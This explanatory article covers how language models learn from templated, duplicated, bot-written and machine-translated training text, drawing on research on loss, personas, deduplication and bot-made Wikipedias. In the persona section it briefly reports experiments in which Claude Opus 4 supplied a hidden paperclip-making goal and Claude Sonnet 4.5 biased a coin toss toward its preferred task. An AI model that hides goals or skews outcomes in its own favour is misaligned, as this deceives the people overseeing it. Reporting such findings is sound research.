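# What language models imitate when training text comes from machines, templates or many hands

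## What a language model imitates when it learns to predict text

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to sequences of words. It can write by drawing one word after another from those probabilities. The models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which developers fit to a huge collection of web pages, books, forum threads and computer code. Because people wrote most of that collection, the models are often said to imitate people.

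Much of the text that language models train on has no single human author. Software fills in weather bulletins and product listings, bots post advertisements, translation programs turn one page into dozens, many editors rework the same encyclopedia entry, and older language models write text that newer ones learn from. What a model learns from such text depends on what its training rewards, which is accurate prediction, a narrower goal than resembling a person.

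### Predicting the next word

During training, the network receives the opening of a document and gives a probability to every word that could come next. The training program then compares those probabilities with the word that did come next. (The network actually predicts tokens, which are words or fragments of words, but the difference doesn't matter here.) Vassar College's *Large Language Models* (2025), a set of lecture slides, contrasts this method with the older n-gram models, which took their probabilities from counts of short word sequences.

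The penalty for each guess is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next word. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for one half, and 6.9 for one in a thousand. For each batch of text in the corpus, an optimisation procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the average penalty.

Suppose that in the corpus the words "the match ended in a" lead to "draw" 70 percent of the time and to "defeat" the other 30. A model that predicts exactly those proportions pays 0.61 on average. An overconfident model that says 90 and 10 pays 0.76, and one that hedges at 50 and 50 pays 0.69. No split beats the true one, and the same holds for text in general:

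average loss = entropy of the text + divergence of the model from the text

Entropy is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can reduce. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the model's probabilities match those of the text. The formula has no term for an author, so training pushes a model to reproduce the distribution of the text, whoever or whatever produced it. This distribution is the model's imitation target.

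Researchers usually report the loss as perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss. Perfect prediction gives a perplexity of 1. A model that can only narrow the next word to fifty equally likely candidates has a perplexity of 50. In the football example, the best possible perplexity is 1.84 because the corpus contains both continuations. Perplexity therefore depends on the text as well as the model, and a low value can result from a capable model or from monotonous text.

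Writing adds a step that training lacks, since somebody has to decide how to pick a word from the probabilities. The main control is the temperature, T, for which the University of Washington's *Large Language Models*, another set of lecture slides, gives the standard formula:

P(w) = exp(z(w)/T) / Σ exp(z(w′)/T)

Here z(w) is the network's raw score for the word w, and the sum runs over all candidate words. At T = 1 the program draws from the probabilities as the model learned them. At T = 0.5 the 70–30 split becomes roughly 84–16, and as T approaches zero "defeat" stops appearing. The slides illustrate why people lower the temperature. Asked to continue "The city of Paris is", a program that always takes the likeliest word produces "the capital of France", while pure sampling can produce "accordion Tuesday gravel". A common compromise is to exclude the least likely words before drawing.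 *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) notes that this raises the loss on human text. Tidy output is therefore a poor guide to what a model has learned, because the network can learn the tail of the distribution, meaning rare words, facts and styles, and still leave it out of nearly everything it writes.

Learning to predict text is the first stage of training. A network that has completed only this stage is usually called a base model, the term Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) use in *The Persona Selection Model*. Developers then post-train the model on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", adjusting its parameters to make the Assistant's replies more helpful, accurate and harmless. A base model can act as an assistant of sorts even without post-training. In an earlier experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, researchers gave a base model fourteen sample conversations,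 and it continued the fifteenth in the same helpful way. The model was still only predicting text, and a useful answer was the most likely continuation of that document.

### Text as a mixture of sources

A corpus comes from many sources. A source can be one person, a group, a program, a language model or a chain of these. If x is a piece of text, then

p(x) = Σ share(s) × p(x | s)

The probability of finding a text x in the corpus is each source's share of the corpus times the probability that the source would produce x, summed over all sources. A model's input seldom includes a label saying which source wrote a document, but the words so far are evidence of which one did.

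Suppose a bot writes 2 percent of the posts on a forum. It uses a certain phrase in half of its posts, while people use it in 0.1 percent of theirs. Out of 100,000 posts, the bot writes 2,000, of which 1,000 contain the phrase. People write the other 98,000, of which 98 contain it. When the phrase appears in a post, the probability that the bot wrote it therefore rises from 2 percent to 1,000 out of 1,098, or about 91 percent.

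That shift affects the loss because it changes what is likely to come next. If the bot follows its phrase with a web link 80 percent of the time and people do so 1 percent of the time, the correct probability of a link is 0.91 × 0.80 + 0.09 × 0.01, or about 73 percent. A model that ignored the phrase and used the forum-wide shares would predict 2.6 percent, and would incur a loss of 3.7 instead of 0.3 each time a link appeared. Training reduces that difference, so the network learns to predict as if it had identified the likely writer, without anyone having to program it to do so.

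If the same post also contains a spelling mistake that people make fifty times as often as the bot does, and the two clues are otherwise unrelated, the probability that the bot wrote it falls from 91 percent to about 17 percent. A long context usually contains many such clues, so a strong predictor can often assign most of the probability to one source within a few sentences. It needs more text when two sources write alike, and if a source supplies only a tiny share of the training text, there may be too few examples for the network to learn its habits.

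Networks do learn to make inferences of this kind. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, invented an encyclopedia whose authors disagree. A third of them believe one set of propositions, A, a third believe a different set, B, and the rest believe everything in both, even where the two sets contradict each other. Each article has one author and lists ten propositions the author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 such articles and trained a small recurrent network on them without labeling the articles by author.

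The network's own articles split much as the committee did, with 31 percent fitting an A author, 33 percent a B author, and 36 percent only an author who believed both. A simple linear classifier that read the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the type of author with 98 percent accuracy, which is about the highest possible. If A and B are equally large and do not overlap, and each proposition is one token, one in sixteen of the authors who believe both will still look like a pure A or pure B author after five propositions, which limits accuracy to about 98 percent. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A articles, it wrote A articles 89 percent of the time.

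The network has learned a mixture and the cues that separate its components, so as a whole it has no consistent representation of its toy world.

### Authors, simulators and personas

People form intentions from their beliefs and desires, then put those intentions into words. A corpus records only the words, but Andreas argues from the toy case that a model that predicts them well should come to represent something like the beliefs and aims behind them, for the same reason that the small network came to represent author types. His real-world evidence includes an older experiment on 82 million Amazon reviews, in which a single unit inside a network tracked whether the reviewer liked the product. The unit matched the star ratings 92 percent of the time, though the network was trained without them. Fixing the unit at one extreme or the other made the generated reviews strongly positive or strongly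 negative.

A second case is TruthfulQA, a set of questions chosen so that the most common answer on the internet is wrong. The model that Andreas discusses gave truthful answers to about 38 percent of them under an ordinary prompt. The figure rose to 58 percent when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and dropped below 20 percent after a prompt full of conspiracy theories. The questions were the same each time and the prompts gave away none of the answers, so only the implied author had changed. Even when answering as Professor Smith, the model got 42 percent wrong, so the implied author cannot fully explain a model's errors.

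Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, generalises the idea. It distinguishes the model, which janus calls a simulator, from the things that appear in its text. The blog Astral Codex Ten explains the distinction with an analogy to physics, in which a model governs how a text unfolds much as physical law governs events, without having any stake in them. Characters in the text may have goals, and one character's goals may be the opposite of another's. On this account, a model trained to be a polite assistant is still a simulator, but one that nearly always plays the same character. *Simulators* also allows for simulated things that are not agents, though most later versions of the idea make less use of this possibility.

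The most developed of those later versions is the persona selection model, proposed by Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. A persona here is a character that a model has learned from its training text and can simulate. According to the theory, a model learns a wide range of personas in pre-training, drawn from real people, fictional characters, and real and fictional AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, with each training example serving as evidence about what sort of character would respond that way.

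This explains some otherwise odd results. In one experiment that the theory's proponents cite, researchers trained a model to use archaic bird names, and it began to say that the United States has 38 states. A person who used those names would probably be living in the nineteenth century. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude has written of "our ancestors" and "our biology". AI characters in the training text also affect what models write. When researchers started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with a thought about hiding its secret goal, the model supplied the goal of making paperclips, a stock example from stories and essays about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues think it very unlikely that anything in post-training encouraged that goal. People wrote the paperclip-making character, but models can also learn characters from the output of earlier AI systems, which no human need have written.

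The persona view explains less about text with no character behind it than its vocabulary suggests, and some of the best examples come from its own proponents. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the words "Please write me a poem about cats", without the formatting that marks a conversation. Instead of writing a poem, the model closed the quotation and continued with the metadata of a Jupyter notebook, a file format for mixing code and notes. It gave the programming language, its version number and the file extension, which software writes when somebody saves a notebook. In another case, Claude Opus 4.5 received only the word "prompt" in curly brackets and continued with a Python script, because the brackets looked like a slot in a program. No persona explains the version number in the notebook file, but the mixture formula easily does, since a sentence with no conversation around it could well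 be a string inside a file.

One response open to persona theorists is to broaden "persona" to include notebook software. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona through the process that generates the data, as the set of hidden characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents. A spam program has very persistent characteristics, but the definition also requires consistent values, and a spam program's values, if it has any, belong to whoever runs it. If "persona" included such programs, it would mean no more than "source".

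The other response is to use personas only to describe speakers and accept that models also learn other things. This response is better, and the texts mostly support it. Marks and colleagues describe personas as one especially important pattern among several that prediction requires, alongside multiplication and the rules of chess. Andreas concedes in a footnote that real corpora include text from automated processes that nobody could call intentional. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) treats a base model as a mixture of personas on the premise that people wrote the vast majority of the training text. A persona is a useful summary of a source where that premise holds, but it may not be elsewhere, even though the formula still applies.

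After post-training, Claude models still mostly continue text outside a conversation as base models do, but not always. Marks and colleagues wrote a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers and one that it tends to avoid, and stopped just before the result. The model continued with the result that led to the preferred task 88 percent of the time, and with the other result 1 percent of the time. Across many versions of the test, its base model typically gave each outcome about half the probability, as one would expect for a coin toss. The later training had added a preference between the outcomes, so claims about what prediction teaches apply most cleanly to base models.

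### Predictors or imitators

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, argues that a model that learns from human text is not limited to the abilities of the people who wrote it, though the word "imitation" might suggest that it is. (GPT is OpenAI's family of language models, but the essay uses the name for language models generally.) He asks readers to imagine a list on the internet in which each entry gives the product of two primes and then the primes.

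An entry in a list of products and their prime factors might read 8633, 89, 97. The person who made the list picked two primes, multiplied them, and wrote the product first. A model reads from left to right, so it sees 8633 before either factor. To put high probability on 89, it must factor 8633, and factoring becomes far harder than multiplication as the primes grow. The third number then takes only a division. Yudkowsky's point is that the loss keeps falling for any model that gets better at this, however far it has surpassed the abilities of the list's maker. He does not expect a GPT to manage it for large primes.

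Yudkowsky also gives more ordinary examples. The results section of a scientific paper reports outcomes that no author could have known beforehand, and a news story records events that surprised the reporter. Predicting a person's mistake requires anticipating which mistake they will make, which the person didn't have to do. He concludes that a GPT's task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking as humans do.

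In a reply to the essay, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed that "predictor" is the right word and that such a system isn't limited to human-level ability. But he doubted that the difficulty of the task tells us much about a system that is far from perfect at it. For example, if each player in rock paper scissors sees the other's move beforehand in encrypted form, perfect play requires breaking the cipher. A program that wins a third of its games hasn't broken it, so the difficulty of perfect play tells us nothing about that program. Christiano also asked whether a model reasons well in order to predict what people write, or reaches good answers by predicting how a person would reason step by step, which can't be determined from the loss. He thought the second was the more useful way to apply models to most economically valuable work.

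Jan Kulveit, another researcher, objected the next day that human brains also devote much of their effort to predicting their inputs, and that this task has no upper limit either. He argued that people and models differ in what they try to predict and in the resources they have for it. A model with finite capacity will not use it to crack random strings or predict random errors. Human errors that follow a pattern are worth predicting, and the simplest way to predict them is often to reproduce the process that causes them, which is imitation in a fairly strong sense. Kulveit later developed the comparison with brains in *Bridging Predictive Minds*, where he argued that the main difference is that models lack a tight loop between what they do and what they then perceive.

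Yudkowsky answered that he had meant only that being human is not enough to do a GPT's job. Kulveit's objection does not refute that claim. But the prediction about how GPTs will think does not follow from it, because a network of a given size, trained on a given amount of text, may not acquire a skill even if its objective rewards it.

An exchange in the comments under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* shows how predicting a text can differ from simulating the process that produced it. A hash is a string of characters that a program can easily compute from a text, but the text can't feasibly be recovered from the hash. Imagine documents that give a hash first and then the text it came from. A faithful simulation of the program behind them would choose a text, compute its hash, and print the hash followed by the text. An unnamed commenter pointed out that training works against this. A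 model that chose a text in advance would assign a high probability to the next character of that text's hash. If hashes use sixteen different characters, this prediction would be wrong about fifteen times in sixteen, and the loss would be severe. Spreading the probability evenly gives a lower average loss. The trained model therefore writes a plausible-looking hash followed by an unrelated text. It predicts each character as well as it can, but the original program would never have produced the resulting document.

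The order of information in a text can also help a model. Tom Shlomi, another commenter, observed that many documents state an outcome before the events that led to it. If chess records name the winner before listing the moves, a good enough predictor prompted with "White wins" might play better than the people in the records. A sceptic in the same thread replied that this would still be pattern matching on human games. They disagree about how capable a real network would become, and the training objective alone cannot settle that.

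None of them disputes that the loss depends only on the text. A short script could have printed Yudkowsky's list of primes, and training would reward a model for predicting the script's output on the same terms as for predicting a novelist's prose. How much of either source the model captures depends on how regular the source is, how much of its text is in the corpus, and whether the network can perform the computation needed. Machine output is often more regular than human writing, so the forum bot, with its one phrase and its link, is far easier to learn than any of the people who post there.

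## Templates, boilerplate and repeated text

Much of the most regular text on the web comes from templates, which are fixed wording with slots filled in differently for each copy. An online shop's software takes each product's name, size and price from a database and puts them into the same description. A company drafts one letter and sends it to ten thousand customers, with each customer's name filled in. Legal text is also repeated, because many software licences require anyone who passes on the code to include the licence word for word, and because small website owners who need a disclaimer usually copy someone else's. Boilerplate is the general name for such standard wording, with or without slots.

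People also produce boilerplate by hand. *Removing Manually-Generated Boilerplate from Electronic Texts* (2007) studied Project Gutenberg, a digital library that then held more than 20,000 books. Its files begin or end with standard notices. People had edited these notices by hand, so no single template matched them all, and a program could not predict which version a file contained.

Collecting the web adds more copies. Most large training corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive that revisits the web at intervals. *LLM360 K2* (2025), the report on an open language model, attributes the repetition in such an archive to common templates that can appear millions of times, popular articles reposted on different sites, and pages saved on several visits.

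### How much of the web repeats

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) is one of the first audits of a web-scale corpus. The corpus, C4, contains 365 million English documents from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. Its makers had dropped lines without closing punctuation and pages with fewer than five sentences. Those rules remove menus and buttons but let through boilerplate written in whole sentences. Google's patent archive supplied more text than any other website, and patents are among the most formulaic documents people write.

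C4's makers had also removed repeated paragraphs, but in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) still found the same 61 words about wedding designs 61,036 times in C4, and a notice about a desktop wallpaper 40,340 times. About 3 percent of C4's documents were near-duplicates of others. Most clusters of near-duplicates were pairs, but the largest had 250,933 documents. Much of this text looked computer-generated, identical except for the names of places, businesses and products. In RealNews, a corpus of news articles, nearly 14 percent of documents were near-duplicates, many of them the same article on several news sites.

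Two years later Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, compared ten corpora. In OSCAR, another web corpus, 38 percent of documents had an exact copy in the same corpus, compared with 49 percent in RedPajama and 66 percent in the Pile, whose makers had deliberately included some sources more than once. The most common duplicate in OSCAR was a notice telling forum visitors to register before logging in, with 1.79 million copies. A request to switch on JavaScript had 990,000 and a cookie notice 854,000. C4 had no exact copies left, but an unusual number of its documents had exactly the same length. Some of these came from a reverse phone lookup site that used the same text on every page with a different phone number.

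Short boilerplate phrases also recur often in web text. *The Pile* (2021) reports that an instruction to select a forum, from standard forum software, occurs about 180,000 times in Common Crawl. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) reports that phrases such as "read more" and "view map" are among the most frequent in most of the datasets, whatever the language.

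Newer corpora combine many snapshots and contain a higher share of copies. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model, reports discarding 66 percent of documents as exact copies before looking for near-duplicates. According to *Gaperon* (2025), removing near-duplicates across 99 snapshots shrank one web corpus by 80 percent, while *FLUX* (2026) reports a reduction of about 34 percent across only two snapshots. These percentages don't estimate how much of the web is boilerplate, because they depend on the number of snapshots, earlier filtering and what counts as a copy. A page that the archive saved twenty times adds nineteen copies even if it isn't a template.

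### Copies count, authors do not

The training loss is an average over words, regardless of author, so a notice copied 10,000 times counts as much as 10,000 separate documents of the same length. A lawyer whose disclaimer appears on a million sites can count for more than a prolific novelist. The wedding passage alone accounts for 3.7 million words of C4, about the length of forty novels, and the login notice makes up one in every 241 documents in OSCAR.

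Each copy of the notice has equal weight in the average, but later copies influence training less than the first ones. Once the network has learned the notice, its loss on each further copy is close to the minimum, so the parameters hardly change. Later copies therefore mostly use up computing time, whereas ten thousand different documents would keep giving the network more to learn.

That minimum depends on the slots. Suppose a notice has two, each filled independently with one of 1,000 equally likely values. Each value takes log₂ 1,000, or 9.97, bits to specify, so a copy carries about 20 bits however long the fixed wording is. That is 13.8 in the natural-logarithm units of the loss, so a 200-word notice has an average loss of 0.069 per word and a perplexity of 1.07. The larger models that Lee and colleagues trained reached a perplexity just under 35 on sentences of news commentary, and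 at that rate 20 bits would cover about four words.

The opening of the notice also adds to the model's loss, because the model must first recognise the notice. If one document in a thousand begins this way, the opening adds about 10 bits, and the rest of the frame adds almost none. Training therefore pushes the model to learn the frame nearly word for word and to learn a probability distribution over what fills the slots.

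Slots in real templates are seldom independent of one another. Lee and colleagues found advertisements in C4 for flights from Halifax to Basel and from Maui to Dubrovnik, identical apart from the countries, airports, months and number of flights a week. A model can predict the airport code YHZ from "Halifax" and the country from "Basel". Such slots therefore carry fewer bits than a count of their possible values suggests, and a model that learns to fill them learns some geography from the advertisements.

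Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, give an example of a model filling a learned template with the wrong values. They prompted OLMo-7B, an earlier model in the Olmo family, with openings from its own training data. One source passage listed industrial rents in Peterson as $5.94 per square foot on average and $5.63 for Class B buildings. The model reproduced the wording but gave both rents as $13.92 and changed Class B to Class A. They had set the model to choose the most likely word at every step, which reduces a distribution of possible rents to a single figure.

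### Reciting, reconstructing and recollecting

A model can reproduce a passage because it has stored the words or because the pattern allows only one continuation. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these cases in Pythia, a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile in the same order. They counted a passage as memorised if a model, given its first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. They called the memorisation recitation if the passage had at least six duplicates in the corpus, reconstruction if the passage only repeated a phrase or counted upwards, and recollection if neither description fitted.

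Recitation made up most of the memorised text at every model size, even though the training data had been deduplicated. The recited prose was largely web boilerplate, liturgy, software licences and other legal text. Among these much-copied passages, those with more copies were hardly more likely to be memorised. Reconstruction barely grew with model size, so the smallest models had evidently learned to continue a count almost as well as the largest. Recollection grew fastest, from 4.49 percent of memorised passages in the smallest model to 11.34 percent in the largest.

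That last increase probably reflects, in part, a growing memory for rare text. But the rules for reconstruction cover only repetition and counting, so text that follows other templates can be classed as recollection. Prashanth and colleagues observe that the recollected code consists largely of such templates, and that the recollected prose is often legal or religious. They suggest that the model memorises small differences in translation or numbering between versions of a common text. These passages have many near-copies, so only their exact wording is rare.

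### When repetition does damage

Memorising takes up some of a network's capacity. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, measured the effect of repeated text by training models on 100 billion tokens each. In the main experiment, 90 percent of the tokens came from text that appeared once and 10 percent from a small repeated subset. For a model with 800 million parameters, the most harmful subset had about 100 million tokens, repeated 100 times. It made the model's loss on new text nearly as high as that of a model with 340 million parameters. A larger subset repeated a few times and a tiny one repeated a great many times both did little harm. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that in the middle range the network is just able to memorise the subset and uses much of its capacity to do so.

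*Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* found that repeating part of the training data did the most harm to a model's ability to copy from earlier in a text. The test repeated the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* eleven times, so that a model could predict most of the text by looking back. When repeated data made up 3 percent of training and was repeated the most damaging number of times, some models did no better on this test than models a third of their size trained without repeated data. On ordinary text, the damage was equivalent to a reduction in size of at most 15 percent. Repetition also damaged induction heads, the parts of a network that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it.

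This experiment repeated a sample of ordinary text, which contains far more to memorise than a cookie notice. Memorising a notice takes very little of a model's capacity, even if the notice appears a million times, so by this account it should fall at the harmless end of the range. Reposted articles are more likely to cause trouble, because they are varied and each may appear dozens or hundreds of times.

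The harm from repeated text doesn't depend only on the number of repetitions. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), a small model trained on only 100 million tokens of C4 did best after 59 passes through the full dataset, with or without extra deduplication beforehand. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) also covers developers who reuse all their text because they don't have enough. In its experiments, repeated text remained useful, but the penalty for repetition rose faster than the number of repetitions, and more steeply for larger models and smaller datasets.

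### From fixed words to sentence patterns

Shaib and colleagues define a syntactic template as a sequence of parts of speech that recurs across a set of texts, so the words can differ. For example, "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" share almost no words, but their parts of speech follow the same order.

Shaib and colleagues asked several models to summarise film reviews, then looked for the most common six-word templates. On average, 95 percent of the models' summaries contained at least one, compared with 38 percent of the human summaries. Length explains some of that gap, because a longer text has more chances to contain a template. Per word, OLMo-7B used templates about as often as the human summarisers (0.041 against 0.040), while Llama-3-70B used them nearly four times as often. For medical evidence reviews, which people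 also write to a formula, 88 percent of the models' texts and 83 percent of the human texts contained at least one template.

Most of the patterns were already common in the pre-training data. When Shaib and colleagues listed the 50,000 most frequent six-word patterns in a sample of OLMo's training text, 75 percent of the model's templates were on the list, compared with 34 percent of other sequences. The model also learned them early. At the first saved checkpoint, after 4 billion tokens, its perplexity was about 200 on text that fitted a template and about 500 on text that didn't. We would expect this, since learning common patterns lowers the loss fastest. These findings also count against the idea that assistants get their stock phrasing mainly from post-training.

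A model can reproduce the structure of a memorised passage while changing some of its words. In the same study, exact matching classified 5.3 percent of the sampled passages as memorised, and matching by parts of speech raised the figure to 6.4 percent. One additional case was a scornful review in which "shy" had become "timid" and "irritation" had become "annoyance".

A model can respond to a familiar sentence pattern instead of the sentence's meaning. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) describe a model that answered "France" both when asked where Paris is located and when given "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", nonsense with the same grammatical pattern. To study the effect in a controlled setting, they trained OLMo-2 models further on 21,606 statements linking pairs such as a place and its country, or a book and its author. Each kind of relation had its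 own sentence pattern, and the wording gave no other clue to the subject.

The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 94 percent of the pairs correctly when given the pattern it had learned for a relation. It completed 40 percent correctly with a pattern from a different relation, though the new wording was just as neutral. Replacing key words with their opposites while keeping the familiar pattern left accuracy at 93 percent. Random words of the right grammatical type reduced it to 13 percent, so the clouded Paris example is an extreme case, and nonsense wording usually did prevent the correct completion.

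In this training set, sentence pattern and subject matched perfectly, which they never do in a natural corpus. The evidence from models without the special training is less consistent. On a task of judging the mood of tweets, OLMo-2-7B's score fell from 85 to 48 percent when instructions reworded with synonyms followed a sentence pattern from another subject area. Llama-4-Maverick scored 33 percent either way. Where the effect occurs, the sentence pattern works as a clue, like the forum bot's telltale phrase.

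### What deduplication removes and what it misses

Developers usually try to remove copies before training. The simplest method computes a hash of each document and deletes all but one of the documents that share a hash. It catches an unchanged cookie notice and misses any notice in which a single slot differs. For near-duplicates, most pipelines use MinHash, a method that estimates how far two documents overlap in their short word sequences:

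J = sequences found in both documents / sequences found in either

With the five-word sequences and settings that Lee and colleagues chose, the program selects a pair for closer inspection with probability 1 − (1 − J²⁰)⁴⁵⁰, which is more than 99 percent at J = 0.8, 30 percent at 0.7 and under 2 percent at 0.6. It then treats a selected pair as duplicates if editing fewer than a fifth of one document's tokens would turn it into the other.

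Such a rule can miss short templates, as the two-slot notice shows. Changing one word alters all five of the sequences that contain it. If each slot holds one word and the slots are well apart, two copies of a 200-word notice share 186 of 206 sequences, so J is 0.90 and the program is practically certain to find them. Two copies of a 30-word notice share only 16 of 36, so J is 0.44 and the program has about a one in 25,000 chance of selecting them, even though 28 of the 30 words are the same.

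Neither method removes a licence repeated at the bottom of otherwise different pages. To find such passages, Lee and colleagues built a suffix array, which sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it. This puts identical passages side by side, so the program can delete repeats of 50 tokens or more. *Olmo 3* combines the three methods, ending with a search for repeated boilerplate. The last two stages reduced the corpus from 12.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar sequence of hashing, MinHash and a check on edits. The model's developers accept some false positives for speed.

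Deduplication greatly reduces verbatim copying. Lee and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on C4 and had each write 100,000 texts without a prompt. The model trained for one pass on the original corpus copied 1.9 percent of its output tokens from the training data in passages of at least 50 tokens. Either of the two deduplication methods they tested brought this below 0.2 percent, without raising perplexity on other corpora.

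Deduplication works less well on the most repeated text. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that it reduced memorization of passages with up to about 100 copies in the original corpus, but not of those with more. This is probably because any method fast enough for a large corpus misses some near-duplicates, and a very common template has the most variants to miss. Lee and colleagues found pairs right on their threshold for near-duplicates, including parking advertisements for two restaurants and two versions of an automatic apology, one promising "unwavering" staff and the other "unshakable" staff.

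Practical shortcuts in deduplication leave more copies behind. The Olmo developers searched for near-duplicates only within each of 32 portions of their corpus, so that stage missed any copies in different portions. Other pipelines deduplicate each snapshot separately. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a collection of state media articles, inherited that method. Its English part shrank from 79 million articles to 21 million when its compilers kept only the latest version from each web address. Reworded copies are even harder to find. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) found text with the same meaning as questions from a programming test in every Olmo training dataset it examined.

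### Why developers keep some copies

Removing more copies doesn't always produce a better model. *LLM360 K2* reports that the developers of the web corpus FineWeb found that deduplicating across all snapshots could give worse results than deduplicating within each one. They suspected that the wider search had removed a larger proportion of the good documents. This is plausible, since pages that stay online for years or that many sites repost are often worth reading. But a high number of copies can equally mean that the text comes from a popular forum program.

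Many developers therefore reduce the weight of copies without eliminating it. *FineWeb2* (2025) keeps one document from each cluster, records how many there were, and uses that number to decide how often to repeat the document in training. *K2-V2* (2025) calls this kind of control over repetition the most important benefit of removing near-duplicates. According to *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025), a document's weight usually ends up growing roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies, or more slowly. With logarithms to base 2, a notice with 10,000 copies would count as about 13 documents. The text that the model learns to imitate then reflects the developers' decision as well as what is on the web.

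*Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling* (2025) found many exact repeats of ten tokens or more within short stretches of Wikipedia and other corpora, and argues that such repetition within a document helps models learn to use information from their context. Hernandez and colleagues found that repeated data damaged that ability, but their repeats were spread across training, where memorising the text lowers the loss. When the earlier copy is still in the model's input, the model can predict the repeat from that copy without having memorised the text.

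Lee and colleagues also raise a possible drawback of deduplication, which they did not measure. Attributions often recur across documents, so a program that deletes repeated passages may remove the credit and keep the content. A model trained on the remaining text could then learn the content without learning who wrote it.

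## Bots, spam and machine translation

Deduplication removes copies, but a program can generate millions of pages that differ enough that deduplication doesn't remove them. Some of the best-documented cases are on Wikipedia, because its software records which account created each article. Such pages are a small part of the English text a model learns from, but a single program can supply most of the training text in a language that has little text online.

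### Encyclopedias written by bots

Lsjbot is a program that turns database entries into encyclopedia articles. Its creator, the Swedish linguist Sverker Johansson, described the process to Wilson in *The World's Second Largest Wikipedia Is Written Almost Entirely by One Bot*. He picks a subject area and finds databases that cover it, such as GeoNames for places. He then writes general sentences with gaps, and the bot fills the gaps, adds categories and links, and publishes the page. Phiddian (2025) reports in *Wikipedia's largest non-English version was created by a bot* that the program contains a few hundred of these sentences. An article on an animal might begin "The X is a Y that belongs to the Z family".

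Most of the bot's output is in Cebuano, which about 20 million people speak, mainly in the southern Philippines. Johansson isn't fluent in it, but his wife is a native speaker and helped write the templates. By early 2020 Lsjbot had created 5,331,028 of the Cebuano edition's 5,378,570 articles, or 99.12 percent. Even if the remaining articles were ten times as long on average, the bot would have supplied about 92 percent of the words.

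In November 2026 the Cebuano edition had 6.12 million articles, second only to English, and 245 active users. The edition in Waray, another Philippine language, had 1.27 million articles, most of them also by Lsjbot, and about 80 active users. The Swedish edition has 2.63 million articles, down from 3.8 million in 2016, because its editors turned against the bot's short articles and deleted many of them. Cebuano editors have found grammatical and factual errors in their edition, but there are far too few editors to correct millions of pages.

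A model that trains on these articles learns the templates' frames and slots, including any grammatical mistakes. It also learns the databases' selection of topics. In 2015, 96 percent of Cebuano articles were about living things and another 3 percent were about towns and cities. Researchers at the University of Technology Sydney later compared how the Cebuano and English editions covered Australia. Phiddian reports that the Cebuano articles gave more attention to natural features and less to cities.

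Templates also narrow the range of grammar in a model's training text. Wilson describes Mbabel, a tool that drafts Portuguese articles from a database. A Portuguese sentence saying that someone directed films changes with the person's sex, so one of the tool's designers, Érica Azzellini, used passive constructions that stay the same for either sex. These sentences may be correct, but a model trained mostly on such text would have few examples of the gender agreement it needs elsewhere.

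Johansson says that his bot, unlike language models, never invents anything. That is a fair description of the bot, but a model trained on its articles can still invent things. Lsjbot gets a river's length right because it looks the figure up, but the articles don't show the look-up. The model can only memorise each figure or guess a plausible one, as OLMo did with the industrial rents.

### Template translation in Egyptian Arabic

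In *Leveraging Corpus Metadata to Detect Template-based Translation*, Alshahrani, Haroon and colleagues (2024) counted 1.62 million articles in the Egyptian Arabic Wikipedia, almost 400,000 more than in the standard Arabic edition. One registered account had created 88.57 percent of them and another 6.99 percent, and none of the leading creators was a bot. A few users had put more than a million English articles through Google Translate with simple templates, without checking the results. Wikipedia's global administrators removed the two leading accounts' administrator rights in 2020, but the articles stayed, and the site's metadata still lists a human creator for every one.

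Articles in the Egyptian edition are short and repetitive. Only 736,158, fewer than half, contain at least 50 words, and those average 100 words, compared with 300 in the standard Arabic edition. On a measure of vocabulary variety, the Egyptian edition scored 46, the standard Arabic edition 71 and the small Moroccan Arabic edition 90. Long phrases also recur unusually often. As phrases get longer, the count of the most common one drops more slowly than in most text, which is what template sentences would produce.

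Alshahrani and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which models trained on bot-generated or template-translated articles did worse than models trained on articles that people wrote. The models were word embeddings and masked language models, which fill in blanks instead of predicting the next word. The articles' lack of content may have contributed as much to this result as translation errors did.

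Separating the translated articles from the rest is hard even when their history is known. Alshahrani and colleagues wrote rules based on creation dates, edit counts and types of editor. The rules assigned 11,126 articles to the period before the mass translation and 155,275 to the period after, but left about 570,000 unclassified. They trained a classifier on samples from the two labelled groups and put it online.

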